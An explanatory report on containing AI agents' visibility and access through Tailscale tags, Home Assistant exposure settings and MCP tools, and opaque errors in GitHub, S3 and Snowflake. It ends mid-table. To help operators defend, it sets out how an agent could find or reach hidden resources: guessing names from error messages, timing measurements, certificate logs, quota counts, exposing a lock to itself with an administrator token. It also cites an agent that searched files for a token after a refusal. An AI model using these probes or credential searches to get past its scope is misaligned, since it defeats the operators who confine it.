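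One-way visibility would not work. Headscale, an open-source version of the coordination server, had a bug that, under certain policies, stopped administrators from seeing tagged servers they were allowed to connect to, because the servers were not allowed to connect back. Headscale's developers fixed this in January 2026 by restoring the rule that permission in either direction makes both devices visible to each other.

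Devices that route traffic for others can also appear unexpectedly. An exit node carries other devices' internet traffic, and a subnet router connects the tailnet to machines that do not run Tailscale. A device can see any exit node it is allowed to use. In *Prevent all users from seeing a certain device*, an administrator had restricted access to a firewall but found that every user could still see it. The reply suggested that another rule might let users route traffic through the firewall.

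### Who may assign a tag

Only a network's owner, admins and network admins can define a tag, and they can apply any tag to any device. Other people can apply a tag only if the policy file lists them as owners of that tag. The empty brackets in the example policy mean that the four tags have no other owners. Tailscale's *ACL Tags* (2022) explains that changing a device's tags requires fresh authentication, which stops users from escaping a restriction by removing a tag. An agent therefore cannot retag its own machine unless it obtains the credentials of an administrator or tag owner, whereas on AWS the operator has to restrict tagging separately.

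A tag can also own other tags. This suits automated deployment, where a tool tagged tag:deployment might add new servers as tag:prod or tag:test. But if tag:agent owned tag:monitoring, an agent with a key for adding devices could use that key to rejoin the network as a monitoring server and gain access to every machine. Ownership does not pass down a chain, so if tag:agent owns a second tag that owns a third, a key for tag:agent cannot apply the third.

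*Grant examples* includes a policy that lets a build system assign the production tag, and warns that the system then needs careful protection. An agent that runs inside the build system might be able to assign the tag too.

A Tailscale device can have a tag or a user's identity, but not both, so applying a tag removes the user's identity. Tailscale separates the two because removing a user from the network also removes all the user's devices, and a company does not want to lose its web server when an engineer leaves. The separation also helps to contain an agent. Without Alice's identity, agent-1 can no longer see her other devices through the same-user exception or benefit from rules written for her. Tailscale's own remote login feature also does not let a tagged device log in to one that belongs to a user.

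This does not work for an agent that runs directly on Alice's laptop, because tagging the laptop would also remove her identity from it. Tailscale advises against tagging people's own devices, so she would need to give the agent a separate virtual machine or container. Tagged devices' keys also do not expire by default, so a forgotten agent machine could stay connected for years unless an administrator removes it or sets an expiry.

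### Running agents on a home network

*Tailscale is the AI control plane* (Gilman and GalexC, 2026) describes a home network that uses tags in this way, with 17 tailnet devices and 17 tags. Each service, such as a database or search engine, shares a network connection with a companion container that runs Tailscale. This gives the service its own name and tag on the tailnet, and the host machine does not expose it on any port.

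Each agent job also runs in its own container, and the system that launches it chooses a tag based on how much the owner trusts the code. Jobs on the owner's infrastructure code get tag:agent-admin, the most privileged of the three. Jobs on other trusted code get tag:agent, which can reach the code server, search engine, database, notification service and internet. Jobs on third-party code get tag:agent-external, which can reach only the code server and the internet. A malicious instruction in a third-party repository might still lead the agent to look for the database, but the policy does not let its container connect to it.

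The policy file includes 25 tests of connections that Tailscale must deny, more than the number of rules that allow access. Tailscale runs the tests whenever somebody changes the policy and rejects the change if any test fails. When Gilman and GalexC added access to a storage device, they first wrote tests to make sure agents could not reach it.

The tests are useful because Tailscale has no deny rules to catch an overly broad permission. But each test covers only the ports it names. One test checks that tag:agent-external cannot reach the database on port 5432, while the rules that give other devices access to the database use port 443. If somebody accidentally allowed external agents to connect to the database on port 443, that test would still pass. Gilman and GalexC's claim that a test would catch any such mistake is true only if another of the 25 tests covers port 443.

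A passing test also does not prove that a device is hidden. A test that agent-1 cannot connect to monitor-1 passes even when monitor-1 is visible to agent-1, because the visibility comes from monitor-1 being allowed to connect to agent-1. The operator should also test that monitor-1 cannot connect to agent-1, and run "tailscale status" on agent-1 to list the devices visible to it.

### What trimming does not hide

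Each map applies to one machine, and an agent may be able to use several. The example policy lets the agent log in to web-1. If web-1 needs the production database to serve its website, another rule will let it connect to db-prod, and db-prod will be on its map. An agent that can run commands on web-1 can find db-prod there and try to connect to it. To hide db-prod completely, the operator has to check the map of every machine where the agent can run commands.

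Tailscale's rules also do not cover what lies behind a machine that the agent may reach. A rule can limit the agent to one port on a server, but a program listening on that port may forward requests to other services. Tailscale (2026) offers a gateway called Aperture that adds a second check for this situation. Administrators label each data source connected to the gateway by whether it contains customer data. An agent in a container with unrestricted internet access can use only the sources labelled as free of customer data, which makes it harder for an attacker to trick the agent into leaking private information. In Tailscale's example, however, the container keeps the identity of the user who launched it, so the same-user exception would still let the agent see that user's other devices.

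Tailscale's *Manage permissions using ACLs* notes that the policy does not affect ordinary local networks. In Gilman and GalexC's network, the machine that runs the agents also exchanges files with the storage device over the local network, so an agent's container might reach the storage device that way unless a separate firewall prevents it. Gilman and GalexC write that an agent working on third-party code "physically cannot reach internal services", but Tailscale can guarantee this only for services that have no other network connection. Similarly, their test that a dashboard cannot reach the internet covers only traffic through an exit node. The dashboard's container could still use the host's own internet connection.

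An agent can also learn names from sources other than the network map, such as a configuration file, a log or an engineer's message. A name alone does not give the agent access, but an attacker who controls the agent can learn from it what to look for.

Some device names are public, because when a device gets a certificate for a secure web address, the certificate and the device's full name go into a permanent public log. Tailscale's *Enabling HTTPS* gives the example monitoring.yak-bebop.ts.net, where "monitoring" is the machine's name and "yak-bebop" is the network's. A writer at iter.ca searched the logs for names ending in ts.net to see what people call their machines.

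An agent with internet access can do the same for its own network. Gilman and GalexC use these certificates for all their services, so an agent tagged tag:agent-external could probably find the database's name in the log even though its own map omits the database. In such a network, db-prod would fail the strict test, which requires a hidden resource to be indistinguishable from an absent one. Tailscale recommends choosing machine names that contain nothing sensitive before obtaining a certificate, because nobody can remove an entry from the log.

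## Home Assistant: which household devices a language model may name

Home Assistant is an open-source program that runs in the home and controls lights, locks, heating and other devices from many manufacturers. Residents can connect a language model to it and choose which devices to expose to the model. The model's prompt lists only those devices, and Home Assistant refuses requests for any others. The reason given for a refusal can still reveal that a hidden device exists, and the model may be able to operate that device through a script. New connections through Home Assistant's MCP server reach every device unless the resident changes the settings.

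### The exposure setting

Home Assistant represents each sensor, control or function as an entity, and one device can have several. A door lock might have one entity for the bolt and another for the battery level. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, residents choose which entities to expose to Assist, the system's own voice assistant, and separately to Google Assistant and Alexa. The setting works like a tag with a yes-or-no value for each assistant.

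The developers' stated reason is to prevent voice commands from accidentally operating sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors. The December 2026 release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), describe one such accident with a less sensitive device, in which sound from a television resembles the wake phrase and turns on the living room lights.

When Home Assistant (2024) first let language models control devices, it gave them the same exposed entities as Assist's built-in agent, which needs no language model. The code has a field for the assistant's name, but "conversation" is the only value it supports, according to Home Assistant's developer documentation. If a model in a kitchen speaker and a coding agent on a laptop both rely on the exposure setting, a resident therefore cannot use it to hide the lock from only one of them.

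Exposing one entity can also reveal another on the same device. If a resident exposes the lock's battery sensor but not its bolt, the model can infer that there is a lock. This became more likely in November 2026, when Home Assistant began displaying the device's name before the entity's name by default, as in "Thermostat Temperature".

### Which devices are exposed by default

Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes every entity as opt-in and recommends exposing the minimum, but users have reported entities exposed by default. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected the defaults to leave out door locks for security, but found that one of two locks had been exposed. The forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes more than 300 entities exposed by default, so many that the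 model recited the list instead of answering questions.

These reports may concern older versions, but the settings could have survived an upgrade, so residents should check the list of exposed entities before connecting a model. Since November 2026, residents have been able to select many entities in a table and stop exposing them all at once. The same menu can also expose them all, which makes it easy to include a lock by mistake.

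### How exposed devices reach the model

In a 2025 version of its source code, Home Assistant writes a prompt for the model that lists only the entities exposed to the assistant, with their names, types, rooms and current states. The model can also call a tool, GetLiveContext, to get the current state of exposed entities.

Exposure also affects which tools the model gets. Some tools work only with certain types of device, and Home Assistant leaves these out if the resident has exposed no device of that type. Hiding every lock doesn't remove the tools for unlocking doors, because the same tools control lamps. If the resident has exposed anything, the prompt includes an instruction to lock doors with HassTurnOn and unlock them with HassTurnOff, so the instruction doesn't reveal whether the home has a lock.

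### A request for a hidden lock

Suppose that a resident has exposed a lamp called "Reading lamp" but not a lock called "Front door". Somebody asks the model to unlock the front door. The model may reply that it cannot find the door, since the lock is missing from its prompt. But it may also guess the name and call HassTurnOff with the name "Front door" and the type "lock". The matching code from Home Assistant, also from 2025, handles the call as follows:

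1. It collects all the locks in the home, including hidden ones.
2. It keeps those whose name or alias matches "Front door", ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. It would also accept the lock's exact identifier, such as lock.front_door.
3. If the call specifies a room or floor, it removes locks elsewhere.
4. It removes locks that the resident has not exposed.
5. If several locks with the same name remain, it tries to choose the one nearest to where the person spoke, and fails if it cannot.

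The code removes "Front door" at step 4, so Home Assistant never sends a command to the lock, even if the model knows its name. A hidden lock also cannot make an exposed lock with the same name ambiguous, because the code removes the hidden one before checking for duplicates.

However, the check needs the assistant's name. If an integration (an add-on that connects Home Assistant to a device or service) omits it, the matching code treats every entity as exposed. The prompt would list no devices, but the model could still unlock the door by guessing its name. Omitting the assistant's name therefore widens access, as a missing tag does under some AWS conditions.

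### "No such device" or "not exposed"

The code records a different reason for each kind of failure:

| The model's request | Result | How the source code describes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on "Reading lamp" | lamp turns on | none |
| Unlock "Front door" | refused | "No entities matched exposed to assistant constraint" |
| Unlock "Garden gate", which does not exist | refused | "No entities matched name constraint" |

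An agent that received these reasons could find the hidden lock by guessing names, then add a room to the request to learn whether the lock was there. Some commands also require a device to be in a particular state, and the code checks the state before it checks whether the device is exposed. For example, if a pause command worked only on devices that were playing, the reason for a refusal could reveal whether a hidden television was on.

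Both refusals raise the same exception, MatchFailedError, and the reason appears only in its text. According to the developer documentation, the result of a failed tool call names the exception. The model can tell the two refusals apart only if the result also includes the text. Developers who write their own tools can choose the wording of the error, and the documentation's example is "Calendar not found".

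Assist's spoken replies don't always explain why a request failed. In *Voice PE issues*, a user of version 2026.7.1 asked about the weather and heard "No weather is exposed," which identified a setting to change. When the user asked Assist to turn on a lamp, it replied only that it couldn't understand. The user spent hours troubleshooting with Claude without success.

By September 2025 the system was separating the two failures, probably to give residents this help. The prompt likewise has the model recommend exposing some entities when a resident who has exposed none asks to control a device. Favouring clear errors is also reasonable in a home, because the person speaking usually lives there and can see the lock on the door, whereas a stranger sending requests to a web service may have no other way to learn what it holds.

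Concealing an unexposed device becomes more important if the model reads messages or web pages that an attacker could have written, or if the device is a safe or a medical sensor. In those cases, Home Assistant could remove unexposed entities before any other check. A request for "Front door" would then fail in the same way as one for "Garden gate", and the error would not reveal the lock's room or state. The resident would lose the helpful message, but Home Assistant could record the real reason for the failure in a log that the model cannot read.

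### Scripts, groups and rooms

A command for a whole room is fairly safe. If a resident asks the model to turn off everything in the hallway, the matching code finds the hallway's entities and then removes the unexposed ones, so the command does not reach the hidden lock.

A script can let the model control a device that isn't exposed to it. A script is a saved sequence of actions, and Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that exposing one makes it a tool the model can call. Home Assistant checks whether the resident has exposed the script, but not whether each device in it is exposed. If a script called "Welcome home" turns on the reading lamp and unlocks the front door, the model can unlock the door by running the script, even if the lock isn't exposed. The script's description may also mention the lock, because the resident has to describe the script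 clearly for the model to know when to use it.

This may be what the resident wants, since a fixed script gives the model one approved use of the lock. A script that accepts the name of a device is riskier. The documentation's example script plays music in whichever room or on whichever media player the model names. Home Assistant converts the room's name to an identifier before running the script, but does not check whether the devices there are exposed. If a resident wrote a similar script to unlock whichever door the model named, the script would open the hidden lock on the model's behalf, making it a confused deputy.

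Groups carry a similar risk. A user in the forum thread *Assist* notes that a group created through Home Assistant's settings appears as a single device, such as light.lamps. The matching code checks only whether the group itself is exposed, so the model could open a hidden lock through an exposed group of locks. According to the post, groups created in settings cannot mix device types, which makes it harder to add a lock to a group of lamps by accident. A scene can set devices of different types to saved states, so an exposed scene could change a lock that the model cannot otherwise control.

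Commands that residents write themselves can also return information about hidden devices. The example in Home Assistant's *Intent Script* reads a temperature sensor and inserts its value into the reply. The template specifies the sensor directly, so the matching code never checks whether the resident has exposed it. Automations can also give a model indirect control of a hidden device. If an automation unlocks the door whenever the reading lamp turns on, a model can unlock the door by turning on the lamp.

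### The MCP server and access to everything

The exposure setting also limited outside agents when Home Assistant introduced its MCP server in version 2025.2. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* now describes two built-in sets of tools, only one of which keeps this limit. With "Device control", an agent can reach only exposed entities. With "Home Assistant", which requires an administrator account, an agent can read every entity, along with logs and history, and perform any action. Conversation agents inside Home Assistant can use both sets, but the administrator set is not available through voice speakers.

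A newly set up MCP server offers every set of tools at its main address and requires an administrator to log in. Installations that predate this option keep their earlier selection, so two homes running the same version can give an agent very different access. The table shows what an agent could do with the hidden front door lock using only the built-in tools.

| Connection | Can the agent see the lock? | Can the agent unlock it? |
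|---|---|---|
| Main address, default for new set-ups | yes | yes |
| Main address, all tools, read-only | yes | no |
| Main address, "Device control" only | not listed | not directly |
| Separate address for "Device control" | not listed | not directly |

The default also includes tools that integrations add later, so an agent's access can grow when someone installs an integration for an unrelated reason. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) presents custom tools as a way to experiment with tasks such as creating automations. These tools run their own code, so their developers have to apply the exposure setting themselves. Since November 2026, residents have been able to install community integrations from a built-in marketplace, which displays a warning that Home Assistant has not tested or audited them.

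The read-only option depends on how developers have marked each tool. If a developer doesn't mark a tool, Home Assistant treats it as able to change things and leaves it out. This is a safe default, but a tool wrongly marked as read-only would still be included. The option applies only to the main address.

The broader tools let an assistant do work that a model limited to a few lamps could not. The November release notes describe assistants that read logs, look up system information and reload faulty integrations. The notes advise residents to give an assistant only as much access as they are comfortable with. For everyday control of lights and heating, the separate "Device control" address is a better choice than the default.

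That address is safer to use with a non-administrator account. The same administrator token works at all the addresses, so a coding agent that can read its own token could switch to an address that offers every tool. Home Assistant's WebSocket interface also lets programs list and change which entities are exposed, so an agent with an administrator's token could expose the lock to itself. An agent with an ordinary account can't use the administrator tools. As with Railway's MCP server, though, an agent that can send its own requests might get around the limit, here through the interface that Home Assistant's ordinary apps use.

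## GitHub, Amazon S3 and Snowflake: one error for "absent" and "forbidden"

Home Assistant's code records different reasons when a model names a hidden lock and when it names a lock that does not exist. For many requests, GitHub, Amazon S3 and Snowflake instead return an opaque error, which is the same for forbidden and nonexistent resources. GitHub, which hosts software projects, reports both as missing. S3, AWS's file storage service, reports both as forbidden, but only to callers who cannot list the files. Snowflake, which hosts company databases, returns an error message that the object either does not exist or is not accessible to the caller.

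Returning the same error for absent and forbidden resources stops an agent from confirming a guessed name by requesting it directly, but the agent may still learn whether the resource exists by measuring delays, creating resources or reading logs. The shared error also makes ordinary failures harder to diagnose.

### What each service replies

| Request | Exists, caller may use it | Exists, caller may not use it | Does not exist |
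|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: private repository | the repository's data | 404 Not Found | 404 Not Found |
| S3: file, caller can list the bucket | the file | 403 Forbidden | 404 Not Found |
| S3: file, caller cannot list the bucket | the file | 403 Forbidden | 403 Forbidden |
| S3: bucket | success | 403 Forbidden | 404 Not Found |
| Snowflake: table | the query's result | usually "does not exist or not authorized" | "does not exist or not authorized" |

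### GitHub reports private repositories as missing

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, the API returns a 404 when a request for a private resource isn't properly authenticated, because a 403 would confirm that the repository exists. An agent without access to a private repository called "payroll" therefore can't tell from the error whether the repository exists.

GitHub also leaves hidden repositories off lists. A company can install an app and grant it access to only some of the company's repositories. When the app asks for all repositories, GitHub returns only those. Through simple reading and listing, the app has almost no way to tell the others from repositories that don't exist.

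A 404 from GitHub can also mean that the caller added a slash to the end of the address, failed to encode a slash in a name, or used an operation that the address doesn't support. An agent that receives a 404 therefore can't tell whether it made a mistake in its request or the repository is hidden from it.

A token without sufficient permissions can also produce a more explicit error, "Resource not accessible by integration", and a header in GitHub's replies lists the permissions an operation requires. This reveals little if the agent can already read the repository and is trying to change something in it. But GitHub does not specify exactly which failures produce a 404 and which the explicit error. An operator who needs to hide a repository can check by requesting it and an invented one with the agent's own token, then comparing the replies.

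### S3 hides files better than buckets

S3 stores files, which AWS calls objects, in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *GetObject*, a caller who requests a missing object gets a 404 (not found) if they have permission to list the bucket and a 403 (forbidden) if they don't. A caller who can list the bucket could already look for the object's name there, so the 404 reveals nothing new.

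*Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* demonstrates the rule with a bucket that contains one picture, 1.JPG. The user may read the bucket's objects but not list them. A request for 2.JPG, which does not exist, returns a 403. After the user gains permission to list the bucket, the same request returns a 404.

In this example, the user's policy covers every object in the bucket, so a user who knows the policy can conclude from the 403 that 2.JPG is missing. The error is ambiguous only if the bucket contains objects that the caller may not read, for example because an operator has limited an agent to objects with a certain tag.

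It is easy to detect whether a bucket exists. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) reports tests in which a request without credentials returned a 403 for an existing private bucket and a 404 for an invented name. An answer in *IAM policy for S3 bucket sub folder access* describes the same difference for a user whom a policy explicitly forbids from listing the bucket. According to AWS's *head-bucket*, callers can learn a bucket's region whatever their permissions, because they need to know where to send a properly signed request.

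An agent with no S3 permissions can therefore test whether a bucket with a guessed name, such as "acme-payroll", exists. The bucket may belong to another company, since AWS customers generally share one pool of bucket names. But AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3* explains that S3 gives a detailed reason for a refusal only when the caller and the bucket belong to the same account or organisation. Outsiders get only "Access Denied", so an agent that receives a detailed refusal can infer that the bucket belongs to its company.

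The detail could also reveal whether a hidden object exists. AWS promises the same status code for hidden and missing objects, but not the same explanation after the code, so operators should compare the full messages.

### Snowflake leaves the cause open

In an example from Snowflake's *Secure objects*, somebody deletes a table, then runs a query that depends on it and gets the error "Object 'DB.SC.MYTABLE' does not exist or not authorized". A caller who lacks permission for an existing table can get the same error. Unlike GitHub's wording, this is true in both cases, and the reader can see that permissions may be the problem.

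Snowflake does not use the combined error for every refusal. Its *Troubleshoot dynamic table permission issues* lists a second message for permission failures, "Insufficient privileges to operate on table", followed by the table's name. This message confirms that the table exists. Snowflake may reserve it for callers who already know that because they have some other permission on the table, but an operator should check this with the agent's role.

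### Searching inside the scope

An opaque error is easiest to get right if the service never looks outside the caller's scope. The more obvious way to write a delete operation is to find the resource first and then check whether the agent may delete it:

```
function delete(agent, name):
    r = find name in all_resources
    if r is missing:
        return "not found"
    if r is not in scope(agent):
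        return "access denied"
    remove r
    return "deleted"
```

If the agent names db-prod, the program finds it, sees that it is out of scope and returns "access denied". If the agent names db-none, the program returns "not found". The alternative is to search only the agent's scope:

```
function delete(agent, name):
    r = find name in scope(agent)
    if r is missing:
        return "not found"
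    remove r
    return "deleted"
```

In a typical database, the change adds one condition to the query, which now looks for a row with both this name and the tag managed=agent. Db-prod and db-none both produce an empty result and fail at the same line, so nobody has to keep two error messages identical as the code changes. If the program searches for the row and removes it in one database command, an engineer also can't change the tag between the two steps.

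The non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its entry on replies that reveal too much, *CWE-204*, gives the example of a login program that reports "unknown username" if the username doesn't exist, and "incorrect password" if the username exists but the password is wrong. An attacker can try usernames until the second message appears. MITRE recommends one message for both cases, "incorrect username or password".

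That corrects the text, but the program still checks a password only when the username is real, so it may take longer to reject a real username than an invented one.

Even a search inside the scope can have this problem. If the database finds a row by name and then checks its tag, it does slightly more work for db-prod than for db-none. An index that sorts resources by tag, then name, lets the database skip everything outside the scope. Kubernetes avoids the problem by returning the same 403 before any search, but this works only if the decision doesn't depend on the resource's tags.

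### Delays, names and totals

MITRE's *CWE-203*, the parent entry, notes that discrepancies can appear in timing and general behaviour as well as in replies. *CWE-208* describes a file server that took a different amount of time to respond when a username existed. It also describes a case where malicious websites could find out whether a file existed on a visitor's computer by measuring how long a request took.

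Network noise hides small delays, but an agent can repeat its requests and compare averages. If each reply varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the agent sends n requests for each of two names, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

σ × √(2/n)

With σ at 10 milliseconds and 2,000 requests for each name, this is about 0.3 milliseconds, small enough to detect a true difference of 1 millisecond. Limiting the number of requests slows the attack. MITRE suggests adding delays so that every calculation takes the same time, but this makes every request as slow as the slowest.

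Creating a resource can reveal a hidden one with the same name. Twilio's *Troubleshooting "Object Does Not Exist" and Schema Mismatch Errors in Segment* quotes an error that customers saw when loading data into a warehouse: "Schema 'XXX' already exists, but current role has no privileges on it". A schema is a named group of tables. The message reveals that the schema exists, which Snowflake's opaque error is meant to hide. GitHub has a similar error code, already_exists, for resources that need a unique name. As with db-prod earlier, rewording the message would not help, so the service has to generate the names or give the agent a separate set of names.

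Totals can reveal hidden resources if the service counts before it filters. If an agent may see only web-1 and web-2, and the service returns those two names with the note "2 of 5 results", the note reveals that three more exist. Page sizes can also reveal hidden resources. If a service divides its full list into pages of 30 and then removes what the caller may not see, a page with 12 entries reveals that 18 are missing. Filtering before counting or dividing the list into pages prevents both leaks.

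It is harder to keep a shared quota from revealing hidden resources. Suppose an account is limited to 20 databases and the agent can see three. If the agent creates 15 more before the service refuses, it can conclude that the account contains two it can't see. The operator can prevent this by giving the agent its own quota, and may want to do so anyway to limit costs.

### Errors from hidden dependencies

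A permitted resource may depend on a hidden one. In Snowflake, a user may have access to a view (a saved query that can be read like a table) but not to the table behind it. When somebody deleted that table, Snowflake used to show the user an error with the table's full name. The error's wording, "does not exist or not authorized", gave no protection because the error revealed a name the user had not known.

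In another of Snowflake's examples, a rule masked data from unauthorised users, checking a table called ALLOWED_ROLES to decide who could see the real values. When that table was missing, the error message included its name, which revealed how the masking worked to a user who was only reading the masked data.

Snowflake now replaces such messages with "Error in secure object", generally when the user doesn't own the protected object. The numerical error code stays the same, so the user can still tell a missing table from a division by zero. This is a reasonable compromise, because the code shows the type of fault but not the object's name.

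Snowflake made the same change to its record of past queries, where other users could have read the original message. Anyone who saw the full error when they ran the query can still read it there, and so can users with an auditing privilege. Most other users see the shortened version.

MITRE likewise recommends putting details in logs rather than error messages, but warns developers to consider what would happen if an attacker could read the logs. This warning is particularly relevant to agents, because engineers often give them logs to investigate a fault. An agent that reads "db-prod: access denied" in a log learns the resource's name, even if the service's error messages hide it.

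### What a simple yes or no can reveal

A service can also reveal facts about a resource by allowing some requests and refusing others. *Conditional Love for AWS Metadata Enumeration* (Grzelak, 2024) shows how callers can use this to learn information that AWS attaches to resources. AWS customers can add conditions to their own permissions, including conditions about the resource they are trying to reach. A caller can set a condition such as "the owner's account number begins with 9" and see whether a request still succeeds.

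An AWS account number has 12 digits, so guessing all of them at once would take about 5 × 10¹¹ attempts on average. Testing one digit at a time takes at most 12 × 10 = 120 attempts. Grzelak used the same method to recover tag values and organisation identifiers.

The method works only on resources the caller already has permission to use, and the caller must know or guess a tag's name before discovering its value. An agent therefore could not use it to find db-prod, but might use it to read tags on a shared resource when the operator has withheld permission to view them. Grzelak advises treating everything in a tag as public, although customers sometimes store passwords in tags.

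More informative errors also leaked information in AWS, where many refusals give a reason, including the type of policy responsible. Grzelak (2026), in *Don't expose yourself in public*, found that outsiders could use these reasons to identify publicly accessible resources. The caller restricts its own session so that every request will fail. The stated reason for the failure then shows whether the resource's own policy would have allowed the request. AWS carries out none of these requests, so the caller can check whether the policy allows deletion without deleting anything.

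One of the reasons, that no identity-based policy allows the operation, was still ambiguous, because it could mean either that the resource had no policy granting outside access or that the resource did not exist. S3 was an exception, because it gives outsiders no reason.

### What opacity costs operators

GitHub's guide to 404 errors shows how much work an unclear error can create. An engineer who knows a repository exists has to identify which of six kinds of credential the program is using, then make up to five checks, such as whether the token has expired and whether its owner has the right permissions. An organisation may also have blocked the app, which the app's owner cannot see and has to ask users to check. If the credential is fine, the engineer then has to check the address for errors.

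In the forum thread *Feature Request*, a developer describes getting a 404 from a correct address because the token was malformed, and asks GitHub to return "Unauthorized" instead. GitHub could do this without revealing whether a repository exists, as long as it rejected malformed tokens before looking for the resource.

Snowflake's error message at least mentions permissions, but it does not identify which one is missing. InsightCloud's *Publisher Snowflake Setup (Grants)* describes an app that needs three layers of permission to read a table. The error is the same whichever layer is missing.

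AWS has made its access-denied messages more detailed. It added the type of policy in 2021 and began adding the identifier of the specific policy in 2026. According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, administrators previously had to work through every policy of that type to find the cause. S3 adopted the change on 13 August 2026. Classmethod found that the identifier appears only for policies stored as separate objects. For a policy written directly into a role or a bucket, S3 gives only the type.

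AWS includes policy identifiers in its errors only for callers in the same account or organisation, and it does not reveal what a policy contains. This works well against outsiders, but an agent normally runs inside the organisation, so it receives the most detailed explanations, as does anyone who redirects it with a hidden instruction. The agent can use the identifier to work out which policy blocked it, but not to change that policy. An operator who wants agents to receive less detail than employees needs a program between the agent and AWS that rewrites the errors.

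### When an agent believes that nothing is there

A "not found" error may also lead an agent to create a replacement, much as Terraform built duplicates at DataTalks.Club when its records were missing. For example, an agent that receives a 404 for db-prod might create a new, empty database and connect the website to it.

A uniform "forbidden" causes the opposite problem. Software that expects "not found" before it creates something may stop when it gets "forbidden" instead. *Bug #38638* describes a case in Ceph, storage software with an interface like S3's. A user tried to write files to Ceph from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. Ceph returned a 403 for files that did not exist yet, and the writes failed. The user's policy allowed every operation, including listing, and S3 returned a 404 under the same policy.

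For an agent that manages servers, stopping by mistake usually does less harm than creating an unneeded copy, because somebody will notice the unfinished work sooner. But a refusal might also prompt the agent to look for a more powerful credential. The PocketOS agent searched files for a token when it needed one.

Experiments are needed to establish which wording works best with current models. Uppala found that hiding tools led models to make fewer calls, but did not vary the error text. An operator could test a particular agent by giving it the same task with each of the three wordings and counting how often it creates a duplicate, keeps retrying, searches for a credential or asks for help.

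An opaque error can also contain advice, as long as the advice is the same whether the resource is absent or forbidden. For example, a tool could reply to requests for both db-prod and db-none with "No resource of this name is available to you. Do not create a replacement. Ask the operator." This gives the agent a next step without revealing which database exists. A model may ignore the advice, so the operator should also require approval before the agent creates anything expensive.

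### Snowflake's setting for inaccessible tools

Snowflake's Cortex Agents service lets a company build one agent for many employees, and each employee's role determines which tools the agent can use. Before 2 September 2026, the whole request failed if even one search, analysis, MCP or skill tool was inaccessible. Now, by default, the agent continues with the remaining tools and the service reports the inaccessible ones as warnings. Snowflake made the change to give users partial answers and spare companies from maintaining a separate agent for each level of access.

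Snowflake's *Inaccessible tool handling* describes three options:

| Setting | If the employee's role cannot use a named tool |
|---|---|
| accept (the default) | the agent continues, with a warning for each inaccessible tool |
| reject | the request fails, with one error that lists every inaccessible tool |
| legacy | the request fails at the first inaccessible tool |

Snowflake makes these checks before it first calls the model. It does not check custom functions or tools that run code. If one of those is inaccessible, the call fails during the task, and the agent receives the failure as the call's result and tries to continue. The initial check of an analysis tool also doesn't cover its underlying tables, so a missing permission on a table shows up only when the tool runs.

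The warning includes the tool's name, the address of the search service or other object behind it, and a message that the object "does not exist or access is not authorized for the current role". But if a developer lets the agent use every MCP server available to the employee, rather than naming specific tools, Snowflake silently leaves out the servers that the employee can't use.

This distinction makes sense if the person who sees the warning also wrote the list of tools. The warning then reveals little because the reader supplied the name, whereas a warning about a server that nobody mentioned would reveal that the server exists. But the agent's developer usually writes the list, and employees only use the agent. In Snowflake CoWork, where employees talk to agents, the warning appears alongside the answer, so a salesperson could see the full name of a search service that belongs to the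 finance department. The warning doesn't confirm that the service exists, but a name in a working agent's configuration is probably real.

The agent may also disclose that a restricted tool exists. Snowflake recommends giving tools clear names and detailed descriptions so that the agent can tell when an inaccessible one would have been relevant. If the agent is not confident that the other tools are enough, it typically explains that it needs more access. tianpan.co's *Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call* warns about such replies. In its example, a customer asks for a refund and a support agent explains that only managers can issue one. The customer learns from this that the company has a refund tool and a role called manager. The post recommends filtering the tool list before it reaches the model, so that it includes only tools the user is allowed to call.

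Companies have to choose between these aims. Snowflake's default is helpful for an employee, who can request access to a finance tool after hearing that it is missing. A filtered list is safer when a member of the public uses a support agent, because that person usually doesn't need to know that a tool is missing.

The default also creates a risk of incomplete answers. If an employee asks for total revenue and the agent can reach the figures for only one of two regions, it may report that region's revenue as the total if it treats its tools as sufficient. A program that relied on failed requests to detect missing permissions now receives a success code, so its developers have to check for warnings instead. "Reject" is the better setting where a partial answer would be dangerous.

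### An opaque reply with a full log

An operator can keep the reply opaque and still find out what happened if the service records the true reason somewhere the agent can't read. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, does part of this for S3. Classmethod found that CloudTrail stores the complete refusal, including the policy's identifier, if the customer turns on and pays for data event logging. S3's access logs contain only the status and error code, so they don't show why a request failed.

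Snowflake's records are less complete. It stores each warning about an inaccessible tool in a log that nobody can edit, but the logged warning is just as ambiguous, so an administrator still has to check whether the tool is missing or forbidden. When Snowflake shortens an error about a protected view while a query is running, it keeps only the shortened text, even for auditors. This keeps the name out of the log but leaves the operator without the reason for the error.

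A service that searches inside the scope doesn't know the reason either, since it never looks anywhere else. It can leave that question to a second program:

```
function delete(agent, name):
    r = find name in scope(agent)
    if r is missing:
        add (agent, name, time) to failures
        return "not found"
    remove r
    return "deleted"
```

separately, for each entry in failures:
    if name is in all_resources:
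        log "exists, outside the agent's scope"
    else:
        log "does not exist"
```

The second program runs after the agent has its reply, so the wider search does not affect the reply's timing, which could reveal whether the resource exists. The program's answer may occasionally be wrong, because somebody could create or delete the resource between the request and the search. Recording the time of the request helps an engineer spot these errors.

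The operator can also look for patterns across errors in the log. Several failed requests for one existing server probably mean that somebody forgot to tag it. Requests for many names that do not exist suggest that the agent is inventing them or guessing, and the operator may want to stop it and find out why. An alert would also warn the supervisor about requests outside the agent's scope, which a "not found" error does not do.

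## Outages caused by wrong labels and selectors

Every design described so far depends on correct tags and selectors. Mistakes in them caused outages at Reddit, Grafana Labs and the UK's Ministry of Justice. In each case, Kubernetes treated the faulty label or selector as valid, so engineers had to work backwards from symptoms that seemed to have other causes. No AI agent was involved in these incidents, but an agent's scope can fail in the same ways.

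| | Reddit, March 2023 | Grafana Cloud Logs, 2022 | Ministry of Justice, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
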